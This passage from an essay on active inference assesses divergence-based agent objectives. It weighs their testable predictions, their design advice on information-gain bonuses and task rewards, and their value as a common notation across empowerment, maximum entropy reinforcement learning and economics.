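Hafner and colleagues offer their derivation as a principled reason to combine empowerment with a reward for input entropy. On the box where three buttons light lamp 1 and a fourth lights lamp 2, an agent with the empowerment target and a predictor that has learned the odds presses the fourth button half the time, so the lamps come on equally often. An agent trained by maximum entropy reinforcement learning favours lamp 1, so a test could easily distinguish the two. But the even split only reproduces the uniform preference that the designer put in. Millidge and colleagues' account of probability matching has the same weakness, because it has to assume the frequencies it produces.

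The choice between rooms is a better case. Nobody wrote into the target that a room with complete control is worth no more than one with none, and this result contradicts the purpose of the objective. Anyone who prefers a working light switch to a lamp that flickers on and off at random is a counterexample to the objective as a theory of people or animals. That would refute only this target, though, and a theorist could keep the divergence and change the preferences.

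The most promising prediction comes from the niche argument that an agent's preferences come from the model it uses to predict. Utilities can always be written as log probabilities, but Gershman notes that whether a person's beliefs and preferences coincide is an empirical question. A researcher could measure an agent's model first and then forecast its behaviour, and the forecast could fail because the researcher can't adjust the target afterwards. In the example with two hypotheses about a sequence of ten lamps, the researcher would use the agent's prior odds to predict which room it will choose.

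This would be hard to test on people. APD's target isn't a person's current belief, so knowing that someone expects a flood this spring reveals little about the target.

### Does it help anyone build better agents?

The advice to add information gain for every latent representation is specific enough to follow, and information gain about a model's parameters did help in Mountain Car, but including every latent can lead an agent to seek useless information. Suppose a screen shows one of 256 patterns, chosen at random each time the agent looks, and the agent's model has one latent for the pattern and another for a hidden switch. Each look at the screen gains 8 bits, while the first look at the switch through the clean window gains 0.531 bits and later looks gain less. If the designer gives information gain enough weight to survive the cancellation, and there is no task reward, the agent watches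 the screen forever. Mantiuk and colleagues' agent did much the same with its randomly moving walls. The designer has to decide which latents are worth learning about, and the divergence provides no basis for that choice.

The claim that task rewards become optional has little support so far. Hafner's later agents still trained on them, and the SEE agents, which trained without them, succeeded in Crafter partly because of the inputs their designers chose. Designers who leave out the reward still express their preferences elsewhere, such as in the choice of inputs.

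A third suggestion is to train representations and policy on one objective. This may be the most useful of the three, but none of the experiments described here compared it with training them separately.

### The case for a common language

A notation can be useful even if it excludes nothing. Double-entry bookkeeping, for example, shows where the money went in any business, sound or failing, although it doesn't explain why a business succeeds.

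APD does something similar for objectives. The usual formula for maximum entropy reinforcement learning contains a reward and an action entropy, so the agent appears to prefer some inputs to others only because of these two terms. Writing the method as a divergence shows that its target also includes the environment's dynamics. Hafner and colleagues point out that, with this target, the designer gives up direct control over which inputs the agent prefers.

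The common form also narrows disagreements. $F$, $G$ and the joint divergence come from different papers and rest on different arguments, but their targets differ by a single factor. Researchers can then argue about whether an agent should get any reward for noise, which they might be able to settle, instead of about which quantity to call expected free energy.

Kuhn's comparison of active inference with economics is a good example of the method. Some active inference researchers hold that expected utility theory is a special case of their theory. Kuhn observes that if they were right, the consequences for welfare economics would be enormous, because economists assess policies by adding up the interests of people who are assumed to maximise expected utility. Writing both theories as divergences exposed two assumptions behind the comparison, either of which an economist can examine and reject.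 The earlier examples assume a linear utility function, and Kuhn's own derivation assumes that preferences don't depend on the action.

Even the cancellation of the information terms is easier to find in this notation. A designer who adds one bonus for empowerment and another for varied inputs, for separate reasons, might never notice that together they can reward noise as much as they reward control. With everything in one expression, the designer can see this in a few lines of algebra.

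The language works only if papers state their targets in full. A reader needs to know which factors the designer fixed, which the agent learns, and which copy the agent's own behaviour. If any factors copy the agent's behaviour, the reader also needs to know whether the target is normalised.
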